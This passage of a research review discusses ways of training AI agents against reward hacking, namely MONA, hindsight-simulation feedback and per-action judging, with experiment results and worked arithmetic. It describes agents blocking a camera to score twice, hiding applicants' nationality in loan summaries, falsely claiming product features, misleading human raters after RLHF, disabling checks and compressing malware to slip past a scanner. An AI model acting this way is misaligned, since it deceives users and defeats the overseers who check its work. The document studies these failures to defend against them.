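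The third experiment uses an agent in a 4×4 grid instead of a language model, so that the researchers could study longer trajectories. The agent can push two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The researchers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

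Suppose pushing in one box takes 8 moves and the trick takes 25. The intended behaviour then earns 0.92 and the trick earns 1.75. The researchers' own measure subtracts 1 for the second box, so the trick scores −0.25 on it.

The researchers computed the best way to play by their own measure, then based the approval for each move on how well a player using that strategy would do afterwards. A MONA agent trained with this approval pushes in one box, while an agent that plans further ahead learns to block the camera.

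*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from the results the DeepMind team released for neural-network agents. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases and never used the trick. Heath, an independent researcher, did not repeat these training runs, so his figures make the original result more precise but don't independently confirm it.

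A MONA agent might avoid blocking the camera only because it never discovers the trick. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The agent unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many updates as an agent starting from scratch. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries.

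Real forecasts are less accurate than this approval, so the researchers added random noise to it. The agent then performed worse when it looked only one move ahead, but looking a few moves further made up for much of this. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without blocking the camera at some planning distances. Removing the approval altogether also made the agent less capable, but it was better at avoiding the trick than an agent with very noisy approval, because random errors sometimes make a bad move look good.

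Agents given ordinary training don't always learn the multi-step trick, even when it would earn them more reward. In an experiment that the team left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half of them, so they could have taken turns buying for a penny. The ordinary agents tried this and signalled through their opening bids, with 0.0001 meaning that an agent could pay more than usual and 0.01 meaning that it could pay less. But they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how the MONA agents bid. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, and the experiment doesn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

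### How long a step should be

MONA prevents only tricks that need more than one step, so its protection depends on what the developer counts as a step. If writing the tests and the program were a single step, the agent would learn to write trivial tests, because they give the higher sum (1.08 versus 0.89).

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to choose the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. The step should also be safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. For a weak agent, the step could be a long piece of work. For an agent far more capable than people, it might have to be very short, though nobody knows how short.

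Lindner suggests choosing the length of a step by working out what harm a model could do in a given time and measuring how well raters judge work of different lengths. For instance, a developer might let a research agent work for an hour instead of a day before people judge its approach. AI assistance could let raters judge longer steps. Lindner points out that chatbot training already resembles MONA, since it usually handles one reply at a time. Choosing the step is harder when an agent takes many actions without a person replying in between.

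A developer can also keep the steps short and let the agent learn from a few later rewards. In M-step myopia, each action is trained on roughly

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r(t+M−1) + approval at the end of these M steps

Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the whole task gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Discounting also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it never cuts off later rewards completely. With γ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 12% of its full value, whereas setting M to 4 excludes it from the sum.

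But a reward outside the window can still affect the current action indirectly. The next action has its own window, which reaches one step further. Rewards in that extra step influence how the agent learns to take the next action, which changes how well the current action scores. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than training on the distant rewards directly, though they can't predict its effects well.

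Longer windows generally make the agent both more capable and more likely to cheat, but there are exceptions. The researchers constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a total of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, because the best choice over one step is also the best in the long run, but a different choice looks better over two steps. An agent can also end up using a trick that takes more steps than its window covers if preparing the trick happens to score well by itself.

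In another version of the camera task, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the window could be before it learned the trick. The researchers could find a safe window because they knew the trick and could count how often it occurred. A developer who doesn't know the trick has to guess how long the window can safely be, and should choose a short one.

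### A rater who forecasts too well

The rater can make her forecast in several ways. In the safest way Farquhar and colleagues describe, she imagines finishing the task herself and judges whether the step would help. The agent is then rewarded only for steps she could use, but she must be able to complete the plan. A less restrictive way is to estimate how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without watching it do so. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.

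She could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on how the task will end, but this can make MONA less safe. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The rater would see only the high price and approve the summary, rewarding a code she doesn't know exists. When the researchers computed approval by simulating the loan decision with a fixed copy of the model, the agent again learned to encode nationality.

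In the earlier example of four first steps, a rater who correctly predicted the recorded reward for the sabotage would likewise have preferred the sabotage to the sound plan.

Filan argues that MONA is safe if the rater doesn't foresee the high reward, or if she foresees it and recognises that the agent would get it in a bad way. The dangerous case is when she can predict the result but not how the agent will reach it. For example, an AI might set up a company and give it a target. The rater can tell that the company will probably meet the target, but not whether it will do so honestly.

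Lindner doubts that people who think a plan through will often be in this position, although he agrees it could happen with prediction markets. He also says the team has no general way to design approval that avoids it. The position doesn't seem especially rare in ordinary work, where managers often approve a contractor based on past results without knowing how the contractor gets them.

Developers would probably also want a model that predicts approval, because raters can't judge every step. Heath tried a simple version in the camera task. He trained one program to estimate the probability that a move belongs to a trajectory with the intended behaviour, and another to estimate the probability that it belongs to a trajectory with the trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

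In the best of these runs, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained his agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. The result therefore can't show whether learned approval is safe, and longer training could have produced either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

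His programs also had the advantage of learning from examples in which someone had already identified the trick. Developers may not have such examples, because MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise the trick.

### Misleading the rater in one step

The programming agent could also cheat within a single step by writing the expected answers into its program. Lindner says this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and that the team discouraged it by penalising long programs.

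Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step tricks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, because an agent has fewer options in one step and can't first move into a situation that the rater doesn't understand. This argument is convincing for a program full of hard-coded answers, which a rater can spot, but less so when the trick is to persuade the rater.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences. After this training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People given 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer accepted wrong ones more often than they did before the training, by 24 percentage points for questions about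 long texts and 18 for programming problems.

Each of these answers was a single step, so MONA would not have changed the incentive. More time might have helped the raters, but MONA also requires them to forecast events that haven't happened yet, which is harder than checking a program they can run.

Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain its action to the rater, which they acknowledge can make single-step hacking more likely. They recommend combining MONA with other methods that help people judge each step.

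### When the method is worth its cost

A MONA agent will almost always earn less recorded reward than an ordinary one, and when the reward is right, this means it performs worse. In the programming task it did not, because the ordinary agent earned its extra reward by cheating. The experiments therefore show that MONA can outperform ordinary training when the reward is badly wrong, but not how much worse it performs when the reward is mostly right.

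Lindner expects it to leave room for agents that are much better than people, because judging an idea is easier than having it. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it himself. Filan proposed measuring this with Go, by training a program on the approval of a strong amateur player and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Filan also thinks that people can understand some surprising opening moves by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200. If he is right, modest look-ahead might recover many good moves that a rater would otherwise reject.

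Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking caused a catastrophe, so developers should try better monitoring first. They expected this to change as systems became more capable, especially if models seemed able to copy themselves.

They also warn against using a monitor as a training signal. In their example, an agent learning to make money on a computer discovers that it can email malicious software, and a scanner catches the software. If the developer then trains the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

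They expect a MONA agent not to learn this, because compressing the software doesn't make the action look better to a rater. But if the scanner's penalty is part of the reward for the step in which the agent compresses and sends the software, evading the scanner is a single-step hack, and MONA would also reinforce it.

Lindner said in 2025 that the team had hoped to test MONA in a more realistic setting but hadn't managed to, and he acknowledged that nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiment did. When the project began, language models were not good enough at long tasks to benefit from such training. He expected realistic tests to be much easier by 2025, since developers had become better at training agents over many turns.

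## Rating advice before and after its outcome is shown

A MONA rater has to predict where a step leads because the method hides the results from her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a group led from Princeton University, recommend showing raters the results before they rate. In *RLHS*, they trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of a chat, and the assistants learned to promise features that the products didn't have. When the customers instead rated the chat after learning what they had bought, the assistants became more honest. In RLHS, which stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates the outcome, so no one has to experience it.

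Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back the multi-step reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent. The hacking returned in their loan task when they used such feedback.

### False hopes in a television shop

In one conversation, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. The assistant can see the specifications of three televisions, but the customer can't. Televisions A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give the resolution. The assistant that learned from end-of-chat ratings tells the customer that B has 8K, and she buys it. The assistant that learned from hindsight ratings recommends C.

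Liang and colleagues score each purchase by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If B turns out not to have 8K, the customer scores −1 for buying B, 1 for C and about 0.77 for A.

At the end of the chat, however, a customer who expects a cheap 8K television is probably at least as satisfied as a customer who expects an expensive one. Training on her rating therefore rewards the false claim. The researchers use the term "positive illusion" for the resulting behaviour, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good features and leaves out bad ones.

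### Foresight value and hindsight value

Two definitions make the difference precise. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the chat, and let s be the actual state of the world, such as what the televisions can really do. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts as a person in state of mind z would. The foresight value of the chat is the average of this quantity over her own beliefs:

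foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

The hindsight value is the average over the predictions of a world model, a program that predicts what the world is like and what will happen in it:

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the customer assigns to s, and P(s | w) is the probability the world model assigns to s given its own information w. The customer's state of mind affects both values because it determines what she buys. It also affects the foresight value by determining what she expects from the purchase, so the assistant can raise that value simply by making her more hopeful.

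Suppose 3 in 10 televisions with an unlisted resolution have 8K, and the world model's predictions match this rate. If B has 8K, it is the cheapest suitable television, so buying it scores 1 and buying C scores 1,010/1,438, or about 0.70. If B doesn't have 8K, buying it scores −1 and buying C scores 1.

| What the assistant says | What she buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
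| B certainly has 8K | B | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| B's resolution is unlisted, C has 8K | C | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The false claim wins on foresight value because the customer believes it, and loses badly on hindsight value.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it wrongly gave B a 60% chance of having 8K, the false claim would have a hindsight value of 0.20 and the honest advice 0.82. The false claim would have the higher value only if the model's estimate exceeded about 87%.

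But the estimate must not depend on what the assistant says. If the world model read the chat and treated the assistant's claim as true, it would give B a 100% chance of having 8K, and the false claim's hindsight value would rise to 1.00, the same as its foresight value. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The assistant's claims then can't affect the world model's predictions, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them.

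Keeping the chat out of the world model's prompt prevents the assistant from causing new errors through what it says in the chat, but training can still teach the assistant to exploit errors the world model already has. For instance, if the world model overrates one brand, an assistant that recommends that brand will get better ratings.

The researchers also prove a bound on how far ahead the simulation has to look. Suppose it covers N steps after the chat, and the customer's reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. The estimated difference in utility between two assistants is then wrong by at most

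γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 18 for N = 0, about 2.2 for N = 20 and about 0.09 for N = 50. It covers only consequences that come after the simulation ends, and it assumes that the simulated steps are right and that the reward is what the customer cares about.

### Training on simulated customers

All ratings during training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, rather than from people. The model simulated the customer and was also the world model. As the customer, it chatted with the assistants of two stores, decided what to buy, and gave a preference between the stores, either right after the chats or after being shown the outcome.

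The assistants were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave advice in three settings: a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each customer chose among three options with a price and eight features. Each feature was listed as present, absent or unspecified. The team collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 separate test cases.

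The researchers used two main training methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then has the assistant write new replies and reinforces those the reward model scores highly. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the assistant directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The simulated customer learned only some of the facts with partial hindsight, as a real buyer would, and all of them with oracle hindsight.

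These are the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | End of chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | End of chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

End-of-chat training made the simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because an assistant that keeps writing new replies has more chances to find claims that please the customer. Hindsight training raised true utility above zero, but only to 0.18, which is not much better than buying nothing.

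The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course settings. It also held when the researchers simulated outcomes with a much weaker world model, the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. With that model, PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12.

Training on shopping also changed how the assistants behaved on other tasks. On four tests of whether a model makes things up, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on average before training, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after end-of-chat training.

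One conversation about dishwashers shows how partial hindsight can fail. The customer needed adjustable racks and wanted the lowest price. Dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, while C ($584) had no information about its racks. The assistant that learned from end-of-chat ratings falsely claimed that C had adjustable racks. The one that learned from partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought A and paid $180 more than necessary.

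A customer who learns only about her own dishwasher will see that the racks adjust and will probably be satisfied, but she never learns that B would have met her needs. Liang and colleagues accept that partial hindsight can still encourage an assistant to hide or misstate prices.

### What two hundred people thought

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. One version had learned from end-of-chat ratings and the other from partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people talked to the first version and ten others to the second. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or about the price. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether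 to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| Measure | End-of-chat training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest assistant, and might even choose the other one. Early ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant correlated with true utility, but ratings of the other assistant did not correlate significantly.

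The differences after the outcome is shown are large and statistically clear, but they come from a very simple simulated purchase. Participants chose from set questions, read replies the models had written in advance, and spent about five minutes on a product they would never own. They lost nothing if the product disappointed them, so real buyers might react more strongly.

These people also only tested the finished assistants, whose training feedback all came from a language model. The study therefore shows that simulated hindsight can produce better advice for people, but not how well training would work with people's own hindsight ratings, which could be inconsistent or depend on luck.

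To check whether the model was a fair stand-in for people, the researchers had 30 people compare two stores in each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B every time, and the model's shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only 75% or 80%. The majority preference also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

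### Loan summaries that sway a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in their loan task. They gave the agent's summary of an application to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, and had it make the loan decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary, in place of a monitor's rating.

This looks like a sensible precaution. The agent can't develop a private code with its later self, because its later self no longer makes the decision that counts. The frozen model also never adapts to the agent.

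However, the agent quickly learned to slant its summaries by nationality again, and the slant affected the frozen model's decisions. Each step's training was still short-sighted, but this no longer helped because the approval already included the later reward.

### Six ways to construct approval

The frozen-model experiment is one point on a scale that Farquhar and colleagues describe. They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. In the loan task, they would have these effects:

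| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What it can reward in a loan summary |
|---|---|
| 1. She predicts how she would finish the task herself | Facts that she knows how to use |
| 2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Anything she can see a use for |
| 3. She asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | A hidden code, if the predictor notices that it will pay off |
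| 4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | A slanted tone that sways her own decision |
| 5. She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | A slanted tone or a private code, if it works in the simulator |
| 6. She lets the agent finish the task in reality | Whatever earns the recorded reward |

The overseer relies on predictions in methods 1 to 3 and on results in methods 4 to 6. The main MONA experiments with language models used method 2. Method 6 is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the approval for each step includes all the later rewards.

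Method 4 does prevent tricks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete. In the camera task, an overseer who always pushes in just one box gains nothing from a blocked camera, so the agent has no reason to block it. But an overseer may complete a trick without realising it. For example, a loan officer may reject an application because its summary is negative, without suspecting that the summary is negative because of the applicant's nationality. The frozen model also rejected applications on the basis of such summaries.

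With method 5, the simulator's gaps offer some protection. Suppose an agent could get its loan decisions marked as correct by exploiting a fault in a real bank's software. If the simulator doesn't contain this fault, training can't reward the agent for exploiting it. A perfect simulator would contain the fault too, so the incentives would be the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The order of the list is based mostly on argument. The loan experiment shows that method 4 can fail, but nobody has compared all six methods on the same realistic task. Heath, for example, left methods 4 and 5 for later work.

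### Whether the two findings conflict

The shopping and loan experiments are similar. In both, the model in training writes a text, another model reads it and makes a decision, and the feedback depends on the result of that decision. Liang and colleagues' method is therefore close to method 4, with the customer as the overseer. Yet the shopping experiment produced more honest advice, while the loan experiment produced a hidden bias.

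One explanation is that seeing the outcome lets raters correct a mistaken forecast but not a faulty measure of success. Success in the shopping study means that the customer got what she needed at a good price. In the loan task, a decision counts as successful if it matches a label that always agrees with nationality and agrees with cash flow only 70% of the time.

Some arithmetic on the loan task supports this explanation. Suppose the frozen model decides by cash flow when it reads a neutral summary. Slanted summaries change its decision in half of the cases where cash flow and the label disagree, which is 15% of all cases. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1:

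| Summary | Average score against the label | Average score against cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slanted by nationality | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The slant raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 when measured against the label, so training reinforces it. It lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.7 when measured against cash flow, which the researchers wanted the agent to use, so approval from a frozen model would discourage it. Nobody has run this second version, but the calculation suggests that the biased label caused the failure and that showing results to the overseer only made it possible.

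A shopping assistant could fail in the same way. If the developer measured success by how many customers keep their purchases, hindsight training might teach the assistant to recommend products that are hard to return. Heath gives a more serious example, an automated system that designs scientific experiments. Even if an overseer sees each experiment's real outcome, approving those with statistically significant results rewards the wrong thing, and the system can learn to collect data selectively or change its hypothesis afterwards.

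This explanation is incomplete because a good measure of success can still fail if the agent controls what the rater sees. In the earlier example of four first steps, step C disabled a check, so the record afterwards showed a success. A shopping assistant can't do this, since it can't change a television's resolution or edit the world model's prompt, but an agent that can edit files or run commands often could. The dishwasher conversation shows a milder problem, in which the assistant benefited from facts that the customer never saw.

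Hindsight feedback therefore seems safe to train on only if the outcome measures what people want, the agent can't tamper with it, and the rater sees enough of it to notice a better alternative. The shopping study meets the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. The loan task was designed not to meet the first.

This also settles part of a disagreement about whether better simulators help. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve with more accurate world models, even if those models aren't aligned with human values. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a perfect simulator brings back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning. Both can be right, because a more accurate simulator predicts more accurately how well a strategy scores. That helps if the score is right and makes things worse if the strategy exploits a fault in the score.

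### What the shopping study means for MONA

Foresight value is similar to approval, and the study shows that such ratings can go badly wrong when the rater gets nearly all her information from the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that telling people what they want to hear is single-step reward hacking. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it will be safer to keep foresight ratings and address such hacks in other ways. One example is scalable oversight, a group of methods for helping people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

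In the television shop, it would probably be enough for the developer to show the rater the specifications that the assistant already has. She could then see that B's resolution is unlisted and mark the claim down before anyone buys anything. This is Christiano's point that the overseer needs to know what the agent knows. Liang and colleagues distinguish the problem they study, mispredicting the future, from being unable to observe everything relevant. The two problems largely coincide in their experiments, where customers mispredict because they can't see the specifications.

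Advice whose outcome can't be looked up in advance would separate them. If an assistant recommends an online course, the rater can look up whether it includes a certificate, but not whether the student will lose interest after two weeks. Even an honest, well-informed rater may predict this badly, and hindsight would give her information that nobody had at the time.

Whether to show raters the outcome also depends on what the agent can do between its advice and that outcome. A shopping assistant has few later steps to exploit, because the customer is the one who acts on its advice. The argument for withholding results from raters is much stronger when an agent carries out a long project itself and has many such steps.

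### Longer tasks

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple question about the outcome may not be enough for processes with many stages. They suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold, but these would be harder to keep independent of the agent. In the television shop, the world model needs only the customer's choice of item as input. Simulating the result of a month-long project would require information about most of what the agent did, including documents the agent wrote, any of which could distort the simulation.

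*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that it matters whether advice is rated before or after its outcome is shown. One model proposes improvements and is rewarded according to another model's prediction of how well they would work. The researchers also carried out some of the proposals to check the predictions. Early in training, the predictions were right 78% of the time about whether a proposal was better or worse than the alternatives. By step 128 this had fallen to 43%, and 55% of the proposals that training reinforced were actually worse than average.

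When the researchers repeatedly recalibrated the predictor, its accuracy declined much less, from 68% to 62%. Throughout, between 30% and 36% of the reinforcement still went to the wrong proposals. The original predictor may have become less accurate because the proposals had changed, because training favored proposals that it misjudged, or both.

The way a developer trains the world model can also make its predictions less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts what happens when a simulated robot pushes an object. At first, its average error in the probability of a dangerous result was only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained it on comparisons from a judge that always told the truth, using the Bradley-Terry method, which turns choices between pairs into numerical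 scores. Afterwards, the model gave 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never happen, and safe pushes looked too dangerous to carry out.

This suggests a risk in using one model as both the assistant and the world model. Liang and colleagues' experiment with a small world model still worked, but repeated training on preferences could gradually make a model's predictions less accurate, even if raters always give their honest preferences. Keeping a separate copy of the model for predictions would avoid this problem.

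Other work applies hindsight to long tasks, mostly to decide which actions deserve credit. For each action in a finished run, *RELACE* (2026) compares how likely the model was to choose it with and without knowledge of the final outcome. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also compares the model's current behaviour with its behaviour in hindsight, using the intentions behind actions. In *HINT-SD* (2026), a model reviews its own failed attempts and concentrates on the actions that seem to have caused the failure. The paper warns that the model's own feedback may reinforce its existing faults.

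*AdviSD* (2026) studies the setting closest to a shopping assistant that handles longer tasks. It trains a model that advises another AI agent over many turns. After the task, a reviewer model reads the whole record, including the final score, and writes a correction for each piece of advice. The instructions for revising the advice forbid using facts that came up only later. Without this rule, if a user mentioned in the seventh turn that she had to arrive before noon, the reviewer might mark the adviser's third-turn recommendation of an afternoon flight as a mistake. Training would then encourage the adviser to guess at facts it couldn't have known.

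Human raters could make the same mistake. Someone who knows how a project turned out may condemn a decision that was reasonable at the time because it failed, or praise a reckless one because it happened to work. The simulated shopping customers had little opportunity to make this mistake, because the assistant already had the specifications when it gave its advice.

Developers could also collect hindsight ratings from real users, which would remove the need for a simulator. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single rating at the time of the conversation can mislead when the consequences come later, and recommends tracking people's judgements over time. But developers would have to wait for the ratings, and users would suffer the effects of any bad advice in the meantime.

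## Judging single actions of long-running software agents

A software agent acts for itself instead of advising a person who then acts, and it may run dozens or hundreds of commands before anyone sees a result. A judge can assess these actions after the run, to train the agent or find out what went wrong, or before each action, to decide whether to allow it. The three studies of agents' recorded steps below use only language models as judges. The figures on human judges come from permission prompts, where a programmer allows or refuses each command, and nearly all of these figures come from one company, Anthropic.

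### The same action with more of the future in view

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, measured how much a model's judgment of an action depends on seeing what follows it. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household where they act through text commands such as "open microwave". The judge was JEV, a commercial model that answers questions with a choice or a score instead of text. For each of 2,849 actions in 167 trajectories, the researchers asked JEV whether the action made a useful contribution to the goal. They first showed it the trajectory up to and including the action, without the environment's response. Then they added the response, followed by a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining steps.

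They ranked the actions in each trajectory by score. Adding only the response moved an action an average of 1.95 places from its first rank, and adding the complete trajectory moved it 3.30 places. The trajectories had about 17 actions each, so random shuffling would have moved each action between five and six places on average. JEV's ranking therefore changed a good deal, though not necessarily for the better. Someone who approves an action in advance has to decide before seeing even the response.

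In one run, the goal was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV scored some of the actions like this:

| Action | Prefix only | With the response | With the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
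| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Given only the run up to that point, JEV rated opening the microwave lower than looking around a second time, which achieved nothing. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 once JEV was also shown the agent heating the mug. When the agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, the immediate response was misleading. It showed that the mug was now in the cabinet, and JEV raised its score for putting it there. Even when given the whole run, JEV rated this mistake higher than walking to the microwave.

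A person would probably have seen the point of opening the microwave, since the goal says that the mug must be hot. JEV had the same information but gave too much weight to an easier part of the task. It showed the same weakness when it chose the actions itself. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent could put an object in its final place but still had to heat, clean or cool it first. JEV gave only 14.6% of its probability to actions that led towards the missing step. That share rose to 77.6% when the researchers removed the placement from the goal. The mug example therefore shows that hindsight can help a poor forecaster, but it doesn't show that the step was hard to judge in advance.

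### Asking whether an action helped

Liu and colleagues also asked JEV how likely the agent was to complete the task after each action, which is close to asking for the action value Q. The question makes sense when the judge sees only the prefix of the run, but once the judge can see how the run went, the answer is nearly the same for every action.

JEV was tested with both questions on 462 trajectories, with the whole run visible. It scored actions that completed part of the task only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked about success, but 0.36 higher when asked whether the action had helped. The instructions for the second question stated that later failure doesn't erase earlier progress and that later success doesn't make a detour useful.

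The researchers then used JEV's scores to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO normally gives every action in a run much the same advantage, based on the outcome. They added half the difference between the action's score and the average score in its group of attempts. The agents learned either household tasks or shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store:

| What the agent learned from | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
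|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Outcome and chance of success, judged from the prefix | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Outcome and usefulness, judged from the prefix | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Outcome and chance of success, judged from the whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Outcome and usefulness, judged from the whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Foresight ratings helped, even though JEV completed only 42.9% of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself. Hindsight ratings helped more, but only with the right question. On the household tasks, asking about success in hindsight gave worse results than using no ratings.

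The small differences in the table mean little because the researchers tested each trained agent three times but didn't report repeated training runs, and they took the outcome-only figures from another team's paper. The cost of the ratings is easier to interpret. JEV scored all 19,200 trajectories in each training run for between $22 and $30, far less than a developer would have to pay people to judge that many actions.

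The tasks allowed at most 30 actions, and the simulated environment checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent had no obvious way to tamper with this check. With longer tasks and a weaker check, the agent might learn to take later actions that make its earlier ones look useful. The same risk arises with mathematical solutions when a judge can see the later lines while marking each line.

### The effect of replacing one action

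"Did this action help?" is a vague question, and He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define a more precise one. Keep everything before step t exactly as it happened, replace the agent's action a with another action a′, and let the agent carry on. The effect of the replacement is the average change in the final outcome Y:

θ(a, a′) = E[Y after a′ − Y after a | history before step t]

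If the final outcome is the only reward and γ is 1, the expected effect of replacing a with a′ is Q for a′ minus Q for a. If a′ is drawn from the agent's usual choices in that situation, the average effect is the negative of a's advantage. Restarting the whole task to try a different action doesn't measure this effect, because the agent may reach step t with a different history.

A judge who has seen the ending also measures something else. Suppose a programming agent has to find the file that contains a fault. At some step it can either read the failing test or search for a keyword. Half of all such tasks are easy and half are hard, but neither the agent nor the judge knows which kind this one is. On easy tasks, both actions always lead the agent to open the right file, and it always recognises the fault. On hard tasks, reading the test leads it to the right file 60% of the time, and it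 then recognises the fault half the time. Searching never finds the file on a hard task. In 100 runs with each action, the results would be:

| Action | Runs that open the right file | Runs that succeed | Success rate among runs that open the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test | 80 | 65 | 81% |
| Search for a keyword | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Searching instead of reading lowers the success rate from 65% to 50%, so θ is −0.15. But suppose a judge sees that the agent later opened the right file and compares the run only with others where that happened. Among those runs, the success rate is 19 percentage points higher with searching, so reading wrongly looks like the worse action. This happens because an agent that searches opens the right file only on easy tasks, while an agent that reads also opens it on hard tasks, where it often fails afterwards.

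Statisticians call this collider bias. Whether the agent opens the file depends on both its earlier action and the hidden difficulty of the task, so a judge who holds that later step fixed confuses the effect of the action with the difficulty of the task. To know θ, a judge has to work from the history before the action or rerun the task from that point many times.

### What the reruns and the judges showed

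He and colleagues tried such reruns with programming agents that had to find which files to change to fix a reported bug. They had 499 tasks from 12 software projects and estimated the effects of actions at 190 points in 38 of those tasks. At each point, they restored the history and let the agent continue eight times. Where the agent kept choosing the same action, they substituted another one, ran it and let the agent continue from the real result. This took 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours in total.

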